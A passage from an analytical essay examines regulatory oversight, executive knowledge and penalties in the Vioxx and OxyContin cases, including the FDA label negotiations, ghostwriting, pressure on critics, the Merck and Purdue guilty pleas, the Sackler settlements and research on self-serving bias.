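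| University researchers | Published results and FDA reviews | Nothing | Unpublished data, and often fees or grants |
| FDA, on OxyContin | No study showing low abuse; press reports of abuse from 2000 | The same as for Vioxx | Consent to a new label, and copies of promotional material |
| Congress's audit office | Purdue's sales, bonuses and promotion | Nothing | Figures on pay and marketing |
| Pain organisations | Their members' experience of treating pain | Nothing | Grants |

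### The advisory meeting of February 2001

Merck gave the FDA the VIGOR results in June 2000, and the agency put them to its Arthritis Advisory Committee on 8 February 2001. According to Waxman, the FDA's reviewers had already described in their briefing a significant excess of clotting events on Vioxx in VIGOR and a trend towards more heart attacks in ADVANTAGE. They also wrote that two smaller trials, 085 and 090, appeared to "follow the pattern observed in the VIGOR study".

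Those two trials compared Vioxx with placebo and another painkiller, nabumetone, so naproxen could not explain their results. They were too small to prove harm, but they were a reason to doubt Merck's explanation and to ask for a larger trial.

The panel did not press for a cardiovascular study. According to Berman, Steven Nissen, a Cleveland Clinic cardiologist, suggested that naproxen had protected patients "at least in part", citing figures from an aspirin trial. The chairman cautioned that those figures were weaker than the other evidence. Nissen also urged the panel not to "overstate the issue of risk" on the label. David Wofsy, a rheumatologist, objected that VIGOR's main purpose had been to study the stomach, and remarked that "further studies are always warranted". The panel agreed that doctors should know about the cardiovascular results, and nobody proposed withdrawing the drug.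 Six months later, in their paper, Mukherjee, Nissen and colleagues used the same trials to argue that a cardiovascular study was mandatory.

Berman counts seven advisers with declared interests in the companies whose products they were judging. The FDA gave five of them waivers from its conflict-of-interest rules, mostly without specifying the interests. One adviser, Byron Cryer, had received a Merck research grant and speaking fees from several drug companies. These ties may have made the panel more cautious about criticising Vioxx, but they don't reliably predict how an individual adviser will act. Nissen, for example, had a waiver and became one of the drug's best-known critics.

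Berman also writes that the advisers with ties voted to approve Vioxx, but the *New York Times* article he cites concerns a different panel, which voted 17 to 15 for Vioxx in February 2005. The newspaper found that ten of those 32 voters had ties to makers of the drugs and voted 9 to 1 for Vioxx. The other 22 voted 14 to 8 against it.

### The label negotiation

The FDA approved a new Vioxx label on 11 April 2002, 22 months after it received the VIGOR results. The advisory meeting took place eight months after the results arrived, and the FDA draft that Waxman quotes is dated another eight months later, on 15 October 2001. Merck and the FDA then argued over the wording for six months. Merck's resistance therefore accounts for only about a quarter of the delay, and Waxman attributes part of the rest to the advisory meeting and the FDA's extra analyses.

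The FDA's October draft put the heart attacks under "Warnings". It advised caution in patients with a history of heart attack, angina, high blood pressure or heart failure, and gave the fivefold difference between Vioxx and naproxen. Merck wanted to move VIGOR to "Precautions", a less prominent section, and to add cardiovascular results from its Alzheimer's trials, which showed no increase on Vioxx. FDA staff at first advised waiting until those trials were complete. In February 2002, they proposed a Kaplan-Meier curve, a graph of the share of patients who have had an event by each point in a trial. They wanted to show how the risk grew with longer use, but Merck also objected to the curve.

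Merck won on all three points, and the label described the significance of the cardiovascular findings as "unknown". But the FDA refused to include the early arthritis trials that Merck's sales staff had been quoting, and it added that the 50 mg dose was not recommended for long-term use. The FDA scientist David Graham later told the Senate Finance Committee that the new label had no effect on how often doctors prescribed high doses.

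The Vioxx label fairly described the cause as "unknown", but it was less fair about the Alzheimer's trials. Gurkirpal Singh, a Stanford rheumatologist, told the senators that the label included the trials' reassuring heart attack figures but omitted the deaths, which were almost twice as common on Vioxx. The FDA knew of those deaths when it agreed to the wording, because it had questioned Merck about them in December 2001.

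The FDA had more bargaining power than these concessions suggest. Merck wanted the label to show the drug's advantage for the stomach and wanted approval to sell Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis. The agency granted both in April 2002, but it could have delayed them until Merck accepted the warning, although that would have kept sound information about stomach bleeding from doctors.

### The warning letter

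The FDA sent Merck a warning letter about misleading promotion of Vioxx on 17 September 2001, according to FDA records. The agency accused Merck of a campaign that "minimizes the potentially serious cardiovascular findings" of VIGOR, according to BioCentury's *FDA warns Merck on Vioxx promotion* (2001). Merck had been presenting the naproxen explanation as fact, but the FDA said that "the situation is not at all clear" and that no adequate study supported the theory, as quoted in California Healthline's *FDA Warns Merck about ‘Misleading’ Arthritis Drug Ads*. It told Merck to stop the promotion and to write to doctors who had received the misleading material.

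The FDA's warning letter was public. Within three weeks, *FDA warns Merck over its promotion of rofecoxib* (Josefson, 2001) reported in the *BMJ* that the agency had criticised Merck for playing down the risks. Merck stopped using a consultant who had given misleading talks and wrote to the doctors who had attended them. But a warning letter carries no fine, and the FDA would have had to go to court to enforce it. Throughout the label negotiation, Merck's representatives kept showing doctors the Cardiovascular Card, with its claim of fewer deaths on Vioxx.

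### What changed in 2007

Before 2007, the FDA could refuse to approve a drug, or withdraw an approved one after offering the company a hearing, but it had few powers in between. It could not order a company to add a warning, and it could require a new trial of a drug already on sale only in special cases, such as when the drug had been approved early on provisional evidence. Threatening withdrawal was of little use in a dispute over a label's wording, because the agency would have had to claim that a drug it wanted to keep on sale was too dangerous to sell.

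Sandra Kweder, a senior FDA official, told senators in 2004 that the findings behind Vioxx's withdrawal resulted from the agency's "vigilance in requiring these long-term outcome trials". The dates don't support her claim, because APPROVe, the trial that led to the withdrawal, began enrolling patients in February 2000, before Merck had the VIGOR results.

The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of September 2007 let the FDA require label changes, plans for controlling a drug's risks, and safety studies of drugs already on sale. It also set a timetable for label disputes. The company has 30 days to propose wording or object, and talks normally last no more than another 30. The FDA then has 15 days to issue an order, and the company has 15 days to comply.

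Under this timetable, the six-month argument over Vioxx would have taken about three months, but the sixteen months before it could have been just as long. The new powers would have changed the label's content more, because the FDA could have ordered the warning it drafted. It could also have required a cardiovascular trial in 2001. The Act's fines are small for a successful drug. The maximum for a continuing violation is $10 million per proceeding, about a day and a half of Vioxx sales in 2003. But a company that defies an order also loses the right to ship the drug.

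Congress also told the FDA to build a system by 2012 for studying the medical records of 100 million patients, which would make the agency less dependent on companies' trials. Congress did not create the independent drug safety office that Singh and the epidemiologist Bruce Psaty had recommended.

These powers are of limited use if the agency can't check what companies submit. Gøtzsche (2011) points out in *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* that an application often runs to tens of thousands of pages, so regulators have to trust the company's summaries. He also blames pressure to work faster. Safety problems later led to the withdrawal of 5.3 percent of the drugs approved between 1997 and 2000, compared with 1.6 percent of those approved in the previous four years. Vioxx was approved in 1999 after a six-month priority review.

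### The journal and its reprints

The *New England Journal of Medicine* could have refused to publish the VIGOR article until its authors fixed it. Even without secret data, the editors could have seen faults such as the inverted heart attack ratio and the lack of cited evidence that naproxen protects the heart. Gregory Curfman, one of the editors, later acknowledged that lax editing might have helped the authors make misleading claims.

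The journal then sold 929,000 reprints, mostly to Merck, for between $697,000 and $836,000, according to Berman. That was enough reprints to give each of Merck's Vioxx representatives about 300. Doctors who received one got an article that omitted three heart attacks but carried the authority of a famous journal.

The reprint sales came after the review, so they can't show that money influenced it. But editors can expect a large company-sponsored trial with a favourable result to sell reprints, and publicly questioning such an article puts that income at risk. Berman cites internal emails suggesting that when the editors published their expression of concern in 2005, they were more worried about criticism of the journal than about public health.

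### Articles drafted by the company

Journals also relied on academic authors to vouch for data that the academics had often not analysed. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* explains how ghostwriting works. A company plans a series of articles around its marketing messages, and its own staff or a hired firm drafts the articles, often from summaries of the data. University doctors then put their names to them, and sales representatives hand out copies as independent evidence. Firms charged $18,000 to $40,000 per manuscript.

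Jeffrey Lisse, the ADVANTAGE article's first author, said Merck wrote the first draft and sent it to him to edit. In July 2001, a Merck employee sent two academics, Marvin Konstam and Matthew Weir, a finished manuscript of the pooled analysis that found no excess risk from Vioxx. *Circulation* published a nearly identical version with Konstam and Weir as the first two authors. Berman calls this gift authorship, while Konstam maintains he did enough work to count as an author. Berman says the journal accepted the article one day after receiving it.

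When a company drafts an article, the danger is that the academic author can't notice what the company left out. Such an article can still be correct, and Merck's scientists knew the trials better than anyone.

### Pressure on critics

Singh had given lectures sponsored by Merck and supported COX-2 drugs until the VIGOR results, which he said "stunned" him. He repeatedly asked Merck for more data, including rates of high blood pressure and heart failure. When he didn't get them, he represented the missing data in his lectures with a slide of a man hiding under a blanket.

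Singh testified that he was then warned of serious consequences if he continued, and told that Louis Sherwood, a Merck senior vice-president and former head of a university medical department, could make life "very difficult" for him at Stanford and elsewhere. Sherwood called several of Singh's superiors to complain. A Stanford colleague, James Fries, wrote to Merck's chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, and the threats stopped immediately. Singh told the senators that Merck had since answered all his requests promptly and, to the best of his knowledge, had hidden nothing from him.

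His praise for Merck's later conduct makes his account more credible. He was not the only target. Gøtzsche writes that Merck went to the deans and department heads of some doctors who questioned Vioxx to put pressure on them, often hinting at a loss of funding. A researcher without a colleague willing to write to the chief executive might have kept quiet.

Critics also hadn't seen some of the evidence. Singh described a 1998 analysis in which a Merck scientist, Doug Watson, compared patients on Vioxx with untreated patients in the company's other trials. Women on Vioxx had more than twice the rate of serious heart problems. Comparing patients across trials is unreliable, but as far as Singh knew, Merck never published the result.

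### David Graham and the FDA

Graham had worked in drug safety at the FDA for 20 years when he testified in November 2004. After VIGOR, he had begun a study, partly funded by the FDA, of patients at Kaiser Permanente, a large Californian health provider. The study took almost three years and found that high-dose Vioxx raised the risk of heart attack and sudden cardiac death to 3.7 times the risk on Celebrex, while low doses raised it to 1.5 times.

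In August 2004 Graham prepared a conference poster recommending that nobody prescribe or take the high dose of Vioxx. He said his managers threatened to stop him from presenting it unless he changed the recommendation. The director of the Office of New Drugs suggested changing it because the FDA was "not contemplating" such a warning. A manager called the study "a scientific rumor" at a meeting on 22 September, eight days before Merck withdrew the drug.

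Kweder said colleagues had raised ordinary scientific questions about the study's design and that Graham had revised his conclusions voluntarily. They thought his recommendation went too far, since the label already advised against taking the high dose for more than five days. In both accounts, managers objected to the recommendation and Graham changed it, so the dispute is about how free he was to refuse. The director's reason supports Graham's account, because the agency's plans have no bearing on whether a scientific conclusion is correct.

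On the eve of the hearing, the FDA's acting head, Lester Crawford, called Graham a maverick who had not followed agency protocols. The committee's chairman, Charles Grassley, replied that Graham's own supervisor had described the work as "an excellent study". Gøtzsche reports that after one of Graham's directors intervened, *The Lancet* pulled Graham's paper at the last minute. The journal published it in February 2005.

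Graham told the senators that the FDA "as currently configured, is incapable of protecting America against another Vioxx". The office that had approved a drug also decided whether to act against it later, and acting meant admitting that the approval might have been a mistake. The drug safety office could only try to persuade the approving office to act.

Graham also criticised the FDA's standard of proof. The agency expects 95 percent confidence that a drug works before approving it. Graham said that it demanded the same confidence before accepting that a drug was harmful, which protects the drug instead of patients. He compared this to leaving an umbrella at home unless the chance of rain is at least 95 percent.

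The comparison is loose, because a significance test doesn't give the probability that a drug is dangerous. The placebo-controlled trials available by December 2000 gave a relative risk of 2.18 (interval 0.93 to 5.81), which was not statistically significant. But for someone who began with no view either way, that result implies roughly a 95 percent chance that Vioxx increased the risk. Nobody outside Merck had combined those trials at the time.

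In *Failing the Public Health*, published three weeks after Merck withdrew Vioxx, Eric Topol wrote that neither the company nor the FDA had fulfilled its responsibilities to the public.

### Oversight of OxyContin

Curtis Wright oversaw the FDA's medical review of OxyContin, so he could have asked Purdue for evidence that slow release reduced abuse. According to *Empire of Pain* (2021), Patrick Radden Keefe's history of the Sackler family, Purdue employees rented a room near Wright's office and spent several days helping him review the company's studies. Wright left the agency in 1997 and joined Purdue the next year, after briefly working at another drug company.

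Nobody has shown that Purdue promised him the job while he was reviewing its drug, and the FDA's reviews contained cautions that the company later ignored. But an official who may later want to work in the industry has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even without a job offer.

As with Vioxx, the FDA could not order a label change for OxyContin. Purdue agreed to one in July 2001, about a year and a half after the first press reports of abuse. The new label carried a boxed warning to doctors that crushing a tablet could release a fatal dose. It also narrowed the drug's use from pain lasting more than a few days to pain that needed round-the-clock treatment "for an extended period of time". The new wording excluded occasional use, but critics later argued that it also endorsed long-term treatment, which no long trial had tested.

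In 2003 Congress's audit office, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), reported gaps in the FDA's oversight of OxyContin promotion. Purdue had distributed 15,000 copies of a 1998 promotional video without submitting it to the FDA as required. Purdue did submit a second version, but FDA staff did not review it until GAO asked about it in 2002, when they found that it played down the drug's risks. GAO, which could not compel the FDA or Purdue to act, recommended that makers of similar drugs submit plans for detecting abuse and diversion, and the FDA agreed.

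Purdue also helped to fund many of the professional bodies that doctors might have looked to for independent advice on opioids. GAO found that the company had funded more than 20,000 educational programmes on pain between 1996 and mid-2002, and had given money to the American Pain Society and the American Academy of Pain Medicine. It was one of two drug companies that funded pain courses run by the body that accredits most American hospitals.

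In 1997 two pain societies jointly endorsed opioids for chronic pain. J. David Haddox, who chaired the committee that wrote their statement, had helped coin the term "pseudoaddiction" and later became a Purdue executive. *Fueling an Epidemic* (2018), a report by Democratic staff of a Senate committee, found that Purdue gave about $4.2 million to patient groups and professional societies between 2012 and 2017.

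Many of these doctors sincerely believed that medicine neglected pain, and they were often right. They already favoured opioids, and Purdue's funding helped them reach far more doctors than their critics could.

### Conflicting evidence and patients in pain

The FDA officials responsible for Vioxx had a reasonable defence. Lourdes Villalba, the agency's medical reviewer, told an advisory meeting in 2005 that "we were not asleep at the wheel," according to the Sun Journal. She pointed out that other studies had conflicted with VIGOR. Janet Woodcock, a senior FDA official, told PBS that there was "very little evidence" for the naproxen theory. But she said the agency still didn't know what had caused the difference after the 2001 meeting, so it decided to put the results in the label.

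The evidence remained confusing after the withdrawal. In *Analysis and recommendations for Agency action regarding non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* (2005), senior FDA officials Jenkins and Seligman noted that Celebrex had raised cardiovascular risk two- to threefold in one polyp trial and barely at all in a nearly identical one. Among the large trials comparing COX-2 drugs with older painkillers, only VIGOR had found a clear difference in cardiovascular risk. Jenkins and Seligman concluded that the older drugs probably carried a risk as well, and recommended a boxed warning for all prescription NSAIDs.

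If the FDA had forced Vioxx off the market in 2001, some patients would have switched to drugs with similar dangers. Others would have lost a benefit, since Vioxx was the only COX-2 drug shown to reduce serious stomach bleeding. Singh had estimated that such complications from older painkillers hospitalized 103,000 Americans a year and killed 16,500. He thought an older painkiller combined with a stomach-protecting drug would be almost as safe for the stomach as Vioxx.

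These arguments justify leaving Vioxx on sale in 2001, but not its weak label, since doctors could still have prescribed the drug with a prominent warning. The conflicting results were also a good reason to demand a better trial. The FDA could not order one, but its advisers could have publicly called for one.

OxyContin also had patients who needed it, including people with severe cancer pain, and withdrawing it would have deprived them of the drug because other people abused it. But the FDA could have reviewed Purdue's promotional videos and challenged its claims about addiction without withdrawing the drug.

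## What executives knew, how they decided and what it cost them

No outside body could force either company to change course quickly, so the choice between warning doctors and protecting sales stayed with a few executives. Plaintiffs and prosecutors have often argued that these people knew about the danger and hid it. The companies have replied that their executives believed in the drugs. That reply leaves room for motivated reasoning. The two explanations predict different behaviour:

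| Evidence | If executives hid a danger they knew about | If they believed in the product |
|---|---|---|
| Private emails | Contradict the public claims | Repeat the public claims and explain bad news away |
| Studies commissioned | None that could expose the danger | Large ones, which they expect to go well |
| Personal conduct | They keep their families off the drug and move money out of reach | They use the drug and leave their money in the company |

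The predictions overlap in practice. A believer may delay a study for fear of bad news, and someone who hides a result may sincerely think others would misread it.

### Merck's plan to reformulate Vioxx

In March 2000, the month Merck received the VIGOR results, its executives sent the company's patent lawyers a "Confidential Memorandum of Invention". According to California Healthline's *Merck Considered Reformulation of Vioxx To Address Safety Risks*, a summary of newspaper reports, the executives wrote that Vioxx might reduce prostacyclin, upset its balance with thromboxane and so raise the risk of harm to the heart and brain. They suggested combining Vioxx with a second drug to lower that risk. On 28 April Merck announced that it had "confirmed the favorable cardiovascular safety profile of Vioxx".

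In March 2001 Merck applied for a patent on Vioxx combined with a drug that blocks the production of thromboxane. Merck's stated reason was that some patients needed aspirin's protection against clots, but taking it would expose them to stomach damage again. A spokesman for Merck's lawyers said the application had "nothing to do with Merck's firm belief in the cardiovascular safety of Vioxx". His explanation is consistent with the application, but the memo described a harm from Vioxx itself.

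The memo shows that Merck's executives took this possibility seriously, but not that they had accepted it, because inventors often describe a problem to patent lawyers before anyone has proved it exists. Edward Scolnick, the head of Merck's laboratories, had been blunter in his emails that month. In a 2005 deposition he said Merck began the project because it knew Vioxx would have to carry a warning. If so, Merck later spent months resisting a warning its head of research had long expected. The company eventually dropped the project. Its lawyers had given the memo to plaintiffs by mistake, and in May 2005 a New Jersey judge ruled that it was privileged and barred it from the trial.

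### Evidence that Merck believed in the drug

Merck's later trials are the best evidence that its executives sincerely believed Vioxx was safe. After VIGOR, the company began VICTOR and ViP, which were to compare Vioxx with placebo in more than 22,000 people, and it planned to analyse their heart attacks and strokes. Executives who were sure that Vioxx caused heart attacks would have been funding trials they expected to show it. Merck hoped to sell the drug for new uses, which made sense only if it expected the drug to look safe.

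Raymond Gilmartin, the chief executive, told the Senate Finance Committee that his wife had taken Vioxx until the day of the withdrawal. By then he had read Scolnick's email saying that nobody could prove the naproxen explanation, so he seems to have believed in the drug despite this direct warning.

The withdrawal also counts in Merck's favour. The FDA had not ordered it, and its advisers voted narrowly a few months later that Vioxx could be sold. Merck could probably have kept some of the drug's sales by accepting a stronger warning. But APPROVe had ruled out the naproxen explanation, and every further heart attack might have brought another lawsuit. The withdrawal shows that Merck acted quickly once it had proof, but it is weaker evidence about how the company treated the earlier signals.

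### The Martin Report

After the withdrawal, six outside directors on Merck's board hired John Martin, a former federal judge at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, to investigate. His team spent 20 months and more than 53,000 hours on the work, which cost Merck about $21 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Merck-Funded Study Backs It on Vioxx Issue*. In September 2006 Martin concluded that senior management had "acted with integrity" and that there was "no basis" for the claim that they had knowingly put patients at risk to protect profits.

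Critics attacked the report's independence. Insurance Journal reported that Mark Lanier, a plaintiffs' lawyer, asked whether anyone would trust a jury he had paid $21 million. A partner at Debevoise said nobody had directly asked the team members whether they had conflicts of interest, though professional ethics required them to raise any. Jay Gould, a securities lawyer who was not involved in the litigation, told the Los Angeles Times that lawyers in this position are "not paid to be impartial".

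Martin had some good answers. He had interviewed outside scientists who disagreed with Merck. He had also worked with William Bowen, the director who led the committee, on another corporate investigation that reached unfavourable findings. Martin also criticised some of Merck's marketing and its treatment of doctors who raised concerns. Three months earlier, Michael Heinley of Merck had called any suggestion of improper marketing "simply false" (Heinley (2006), in *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*).

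The Martin report is less convincing about who was responsible. It traced the aggressive tactics to the sales team and found no evidence that senior managers had encouraged them, according to Pharmaceutical Executive's *'Merck Did Nothing Wrong,' Martin Report says* (2006). But Merck sent the bulletins telling representatives not to raise VIGOR, and a senior vice-president complained to Gurkirpal Singh's superiors.

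Martin's main finding also answers a narrow question. Bowen said the board wanted to know whether senior people had "knowingly" put patients at risk. A manager who had convinced himself of the naproxen explanation would not have done so knowingly. Martin concluded that Merck's scientists had been wrong about the cause of the heart attacks but had not set out to hide the danger, which is what one would expect from motivated reasoning.

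Motivated reasoning explains well why Merck believed that naproxen protected the heart. But Merck's staff also made deliberate choices that motivated reasoning does not explain. Alise Reicin pressed for a different cause of death to be recorded in the ADVANTAGE trial "so that we don't raise concerns", and sales representatives offered doctors favourable data that was not on Vioxx's label while refusing to discuss the VIGOR trial. Reicin and the representatives could have made these choices while believing that Vioxx was safe.

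### Jury verdicts and Merck's guilty plea

Juries disagreed about Merck's liability over Vioxx, and by September 2006 each side had won four cases. In August 2005 a Texas jury awarded $253.4 million to the widow of Robert Ernst, but an appeals court reversed the judgment in 2008 for lack of evidence that Vioxx had caused his death. In a joint New Jersey case, John McDarby won $4.5 million and Thomas Cona won $45, the cost of his medication. Another New Jersey jury cleared Merck in the case of Frederick Humeston. The judge threw out that verdict, partly because of what the *New England Journal of Medicine* had since disclosed about VIGOR, and a second jury awarded Humeston and his wife $20 million in 2007. These individual outcomes come from the UCSF Industry Documents Library's *Vioxx Litigation Documents*.

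The verdicts are a poor guide to what executives knew, because plaintiffs also had to show that Vioxx had probably caused their own heart attacks. If a drug multiplies the risk by R, the share of users' heart attacks that it causes is

(R − 1) / R

VIGOR's relative risk of 5 implies that Vioxx caused 80 percent of the cases among patients who took it. APPROVe's relative risk of 1.92 for clotting events implies 48 percent, just short of "more likely than not". A jury could therefore believe that Merck had misled doctors and still find that a particular plaintiff had not proved that Vioxx caused his injury.

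Merck settled about 50,000 lawsuits for $4.85 billion in 2007, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Merck will pay $950M to settle Vioxx investigation*. The average was about $97,000 per lawsuit.

Merck ended the federal case in 2011 by pleading guilty to one misdemeanour for promoting Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis for nearly three years before the FDA approved that use. It agreed to a criminal fine of $321.6 million and a civil settlement of $628.4 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Pharmaceutical Company Merck Sharp & Dohme to Pay Nearly One Billion*. The civil settlement covered allegations that Merck's representatives had made misleading statements about the drug's effects on the heart. Merck did not admit those allegations, and its general counsel, Bruce Kuhlik, said it had "acted responsibly and in good faith" (Pharmaceutical Processing World's *Merck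 & Co. to pay $950M to settle Vioxx probe*). Because the guilty plea concerned only the arthritis promotion, it is not evidence for or against Martin's conclusion about the heart risk.

### What Purdue's executives admitted

In May 2007 The Purdue Frederick Company, one of the Purdue companies, pleaded guilty alongside three executives: Michael Friedman, the president; Howard Udell, the chief legal officer; and Paul Goldenheim, the former chief scientific officer. The company admitted to a felony, misbranding OxyContin with intent to defraud or mislead, while the executives admitted only to a misdemeanour, as "responsible corporate officers".

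Under that doctrine, prosecutors must show that an executive had the responsibility and authority to prevent the offence or promptly correct it, but not that he knew about it. The law firm Ropes & Gray objected in *DOJ Intensifies Pressure Against Corporate Executives in Off-Label Marketing Arena* (2007) that the government had revived a rarely used theory to convict people "who had done nothing wrong". The case for the doctrine is that, without it, an executive gains by not asking what the sales force is telling doctors.

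The pleas can't prove that the three men lied, but they leave open that the men knew some of what was in the statement of facts filed in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Virginia. The men did not agree that they had personal knowledge "of all of the matters" in it, which is narrower than denying any knowledge. One of those matters was the decision in May 1997 not to correct doctors who thought oxycodone was weaker than morphine. The statement attributes the decision to unnamed staff, but Friedman had told Richard Sackler of such a plan that month.

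Judge Jones, who accepted the pleas, called the question of prison "a close one". In *United States of America v. The Purdue Frederick Company, Inc*, he noted that the men had been "generously rewarded" for running the business, but he would not imprison them without proof that they had known of the wrongdoing. They received three years' probation and 400 hours of community service, according to MM+M. Friedman also paid $19 million, Udell $8 million and Goldenheim $7.5 million.

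The government then barred all three from federal health programmes, which can end a career in the drug industry. An administrative judge upheld a 15-year ban in 2009, according to the health department's inspector general (HHS-OIG, 2009). The department later shortened it to 12 years. In 2012 an appeals court accepted the legal basis for the ban but found its length arbitrary (Fleder, 2012, *D.C. Circuit Decides Case Involving Exclusion of Former Purdue Executives*).

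### The Sackler family's position

Members of the Sackler family have denied wrongdoing, and prosecutors did not charge any of them in 2007 or 2020. In 2020 the family agreed to pay $225 million to settle civil claims about the conduct of five members, including Richard Sackler. The government alleged that the five knew in 2012 that the legitimate market for Purdue's opioids had shrunk, asked executives to win back the lost sales and approved a campaign aimed at the heaviest prescribers. It also alleged that Purdue, at the five members' request, moved assets into family companies and trusts to keep those assets from future creditors. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Global Resolution of Criminal and Civil Investigations* describes these claims as "allegations only", since no court had ruled on them.

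Richard Sackler's emails from 2001 fit motivated reasoning fairly well, because he blamed drug abusers in private much as Purdue did in public. Purdue's handling of studies looks worse. It never commissioned a study to test whether OxyContin was less addictive, and when an employee mentioned the bad press, a supervisor advised against writing up the withdrawal data.

Concealment explains Purdue's conduct after 2007 better than belief in the drug does. The company admitted telling the DEA that its controls against opioid diversion worked while it marketed to doctors it had good reason to suspect of diverting opioids. Belief in the drug can't explain a false statement about Purdue's own behaviour. The company's plea does not establish which executives or owners knew.

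The Sackler family's withdrawals from Purdue are the main evidence of its members' personal conduct. They received about $10.7 billion from the company between 2008 and 2018 and said that nearly half went to taxes for the business, according to *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve* (Mulvihill, 2026). Owners normally take money out of a profitable private company, but large withdrawals after a guilty plea could also mean that the family feared more lawsuits. They could have feared those lawsuits even if they thought them unjust.

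### Experiments on self-serving judgement

Psychologists have tested how easily people come to believe what suits their side. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports an experiment in which 139 professional auditors assessed five ambiguous accounting problems. Half imagined that the company under review had hired them, and half imagined working for an outside investor. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for those who imagined working for the investor. The auditors had reason to be careful, because they had recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that collapsed after a criminal conviction.

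In a second experiment, 112 people played buyers, sellers and their agents in the sale of a company. Each agent privately estimated the company's value and earned a bonus for coming close to the experts' figure of $14 million. Sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents $9.8 million, although both had read the same documents. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, but those estimates averaged $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

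Agents on a flat fee were biased too, and the payment method made no significant difference. Moore and colleagues conclude that answering to one side influenced agents more than money did. But the study had only 56 agents and stakes of a few dollars, so they could not rule out that a large bonus distorts judgement further.

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, gave 98 business students the same 27 pages about a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident and paired them as plaintiff and defendant. Each student predicted what a judge had awarded, with a reward for accuracy, and each pair then had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement while legal fees mounted. Plaintiffs predicted awards about $21,800 higher than defendants did, and 35 percent of pairs failed to settle. When students first listed the weaknesses in their own case, the gap fell to about $4,700 and 4 percent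 of pairs failed to settle.

In earlier work by the same researchers, telling people about the bias did not help. People expected their opponents to show it but thought they themselves were immune.

The size of the effect is uncertain. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated an older version of the experiment, in which people learned their role either before or after reading the case. Again, those who learned it beforehand settled less often, but the difference was much smaller than in the original, and one statistical test favoured no effect.

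These experiments make Merck's claim that its scientists were sincere more believable, but also less reassuring. If an hour in a role can shift someone's honest estimate, years of work on a drug presumably could too. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls this gradual process "moral seduction" and argues that professionals often don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

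But no experiment can show whether a particular executive was biased or lying. Unlike the participants, who had a fixed set of documents and could not harm anyone, Merck and Purdue could have gathered more evidence, and their mistakes harmed patients. The remedy that worked on students may also be too weak for a company. Scolnick and his colleague Briggs Morrison both wrote down the main weakness in Merck's case, but Merck kept making the same case.

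### What Purdue and its owners paid

In the 2007 case Purdue agreed to pay $600 million, and its three executives another $34.5 million. The company's criminal fine was legally capped at $500,000, so nearly all the money came from forfeiture and negotiated settlements. Purdue's $600 million was about 21 percent of the roughly $2.8 billion it had taken in from OxyContin between January 1996 and June 2001, the period its plea covered.

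In 2020 the government announced more than $8 billion in penalties and claims against Purdue. *DOJ makes $8B settlement with Purdue Pharma* (Katersky, Barr and Mallin, 2020) called the sum largely symbolic because the bankrupt company could not pay it. Judge Madeline Cox Arleo imposed the criminal part, $5.5 billion, on 28 April 2026. Under the plea deal, the government will collect $225 million, about 4 percent of that, so that more of Purdue's assets go to its other creditors (KTVU, *$5.5B judgment against Purdue Pharma paves way for opioid deal*, 2026). The $225 million equals roughly a month of OxyContin sales at the 2013 rate. Arleo said that "those who started the epidemic will not serve a sentence" (Mulvihill).

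Most of the money will come from a separate bankruptcy settlement worth $7.4 billion, in force since 1 May 2026. In 2024 the Supreme Court rejected an earlier plan that would have protected the Sacklers even from lawsuits by people who had not agreed to it, and the family then offered more. Under the new plan the Sacklers will pay between $6.5 billion and $7 billion, and only creditors who consent give up their claims against them, according to *Purdue Pharma completes chapter 11 restructuring*, an account by Purdue's lawyers at Davis Polk.

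Individual victims will share up to $865 million, and most payments should fall between $8,000 and $16,000. Some people may get nothing because they can't find decades-old prescription records.

Purdue no longer exists. Its successor, Knoa Pharma, belongs to an independent foundation and doesn't have to maximise profits. It is barred from marketing opioids, and an outside monitor checks its conduct. Purdue and the Sacklers must publish more than 30 million documents, according to KTVU's *$7.4 billion Purdue Pharma, Sackler family opioid settlement now in effect*. Until now, outsiders have mostly seen emails that prosecutors and plaintiffs selected. These documents may show which executives and owners knew that Purdue's assurances to the DEA were false.

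### Would the penalties have deterred them?

A penalty deters someone who thinks only about money if

p × F / (1 + r)^t > G

where p is the chance of having to pay, F is the penalty, t is the delay in years, r is the yearly return the money could earn in the meantime, and G is the extra profit from the misconduct. Delay matters a great deal. At 10 percent a year, a dollar due in ten years costs only 39 cents today.

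The table below assumes the penalty was certain (p = 1) and values it at the time the money came in. Vioxx sales after VIGOR are estimated at about $2.4 billion a year for four and a half years. The family's figure assumes the family kept $5.5 billion after tax and will pay $7 billion, on the published schedule until 2029 and then in equal instalments until 2040.

| Money received | Penalty | Penalty as a share of that money | Same, at 5 percent a year | Same, at 10 percent a year |
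|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merck: about $10.8 billion in Vioxx sales, 2000–2004 | $5.8 billion | 54% | 40% | 30% |
| Purdue: $2.8 billion in OxyContin sales, 1996–2001 | $0.6 billion | 21% | 15% | 11% |
| Sackler family: about $5.5 billion after tax, 2008–2018 | $7 billion | 127% | 53% | 24% |

Tablets are cheap to make, so suppose each extra dollar of sales brought in 80 cents of profit. Purdue then profited from its false claims, even after the 2007 penalty, if they produced more than 13 to 19 percent of its sales, depending on the rate of return. They could easily have produced that much, because they addressed the main worry doctors had raised in Purdue's market research. An executive who foresaw the penalty exactly would have had little financial reason to stop making the claims.

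Merck's gains and losses were closer to even. Playing down the risk paid only if an honest warning would have cut Vioxx sales by more than 38 to 50 percent. That calculation leaves out Merck's legal costs, the sales it might have kept after 2004 with a proper label, and the 27 percent fall in its share price on the day it withdrew the drug. The shares had largely recovered by September 2006. With perfect foresight, Merck would probably have done better to warn doctors in 2000.

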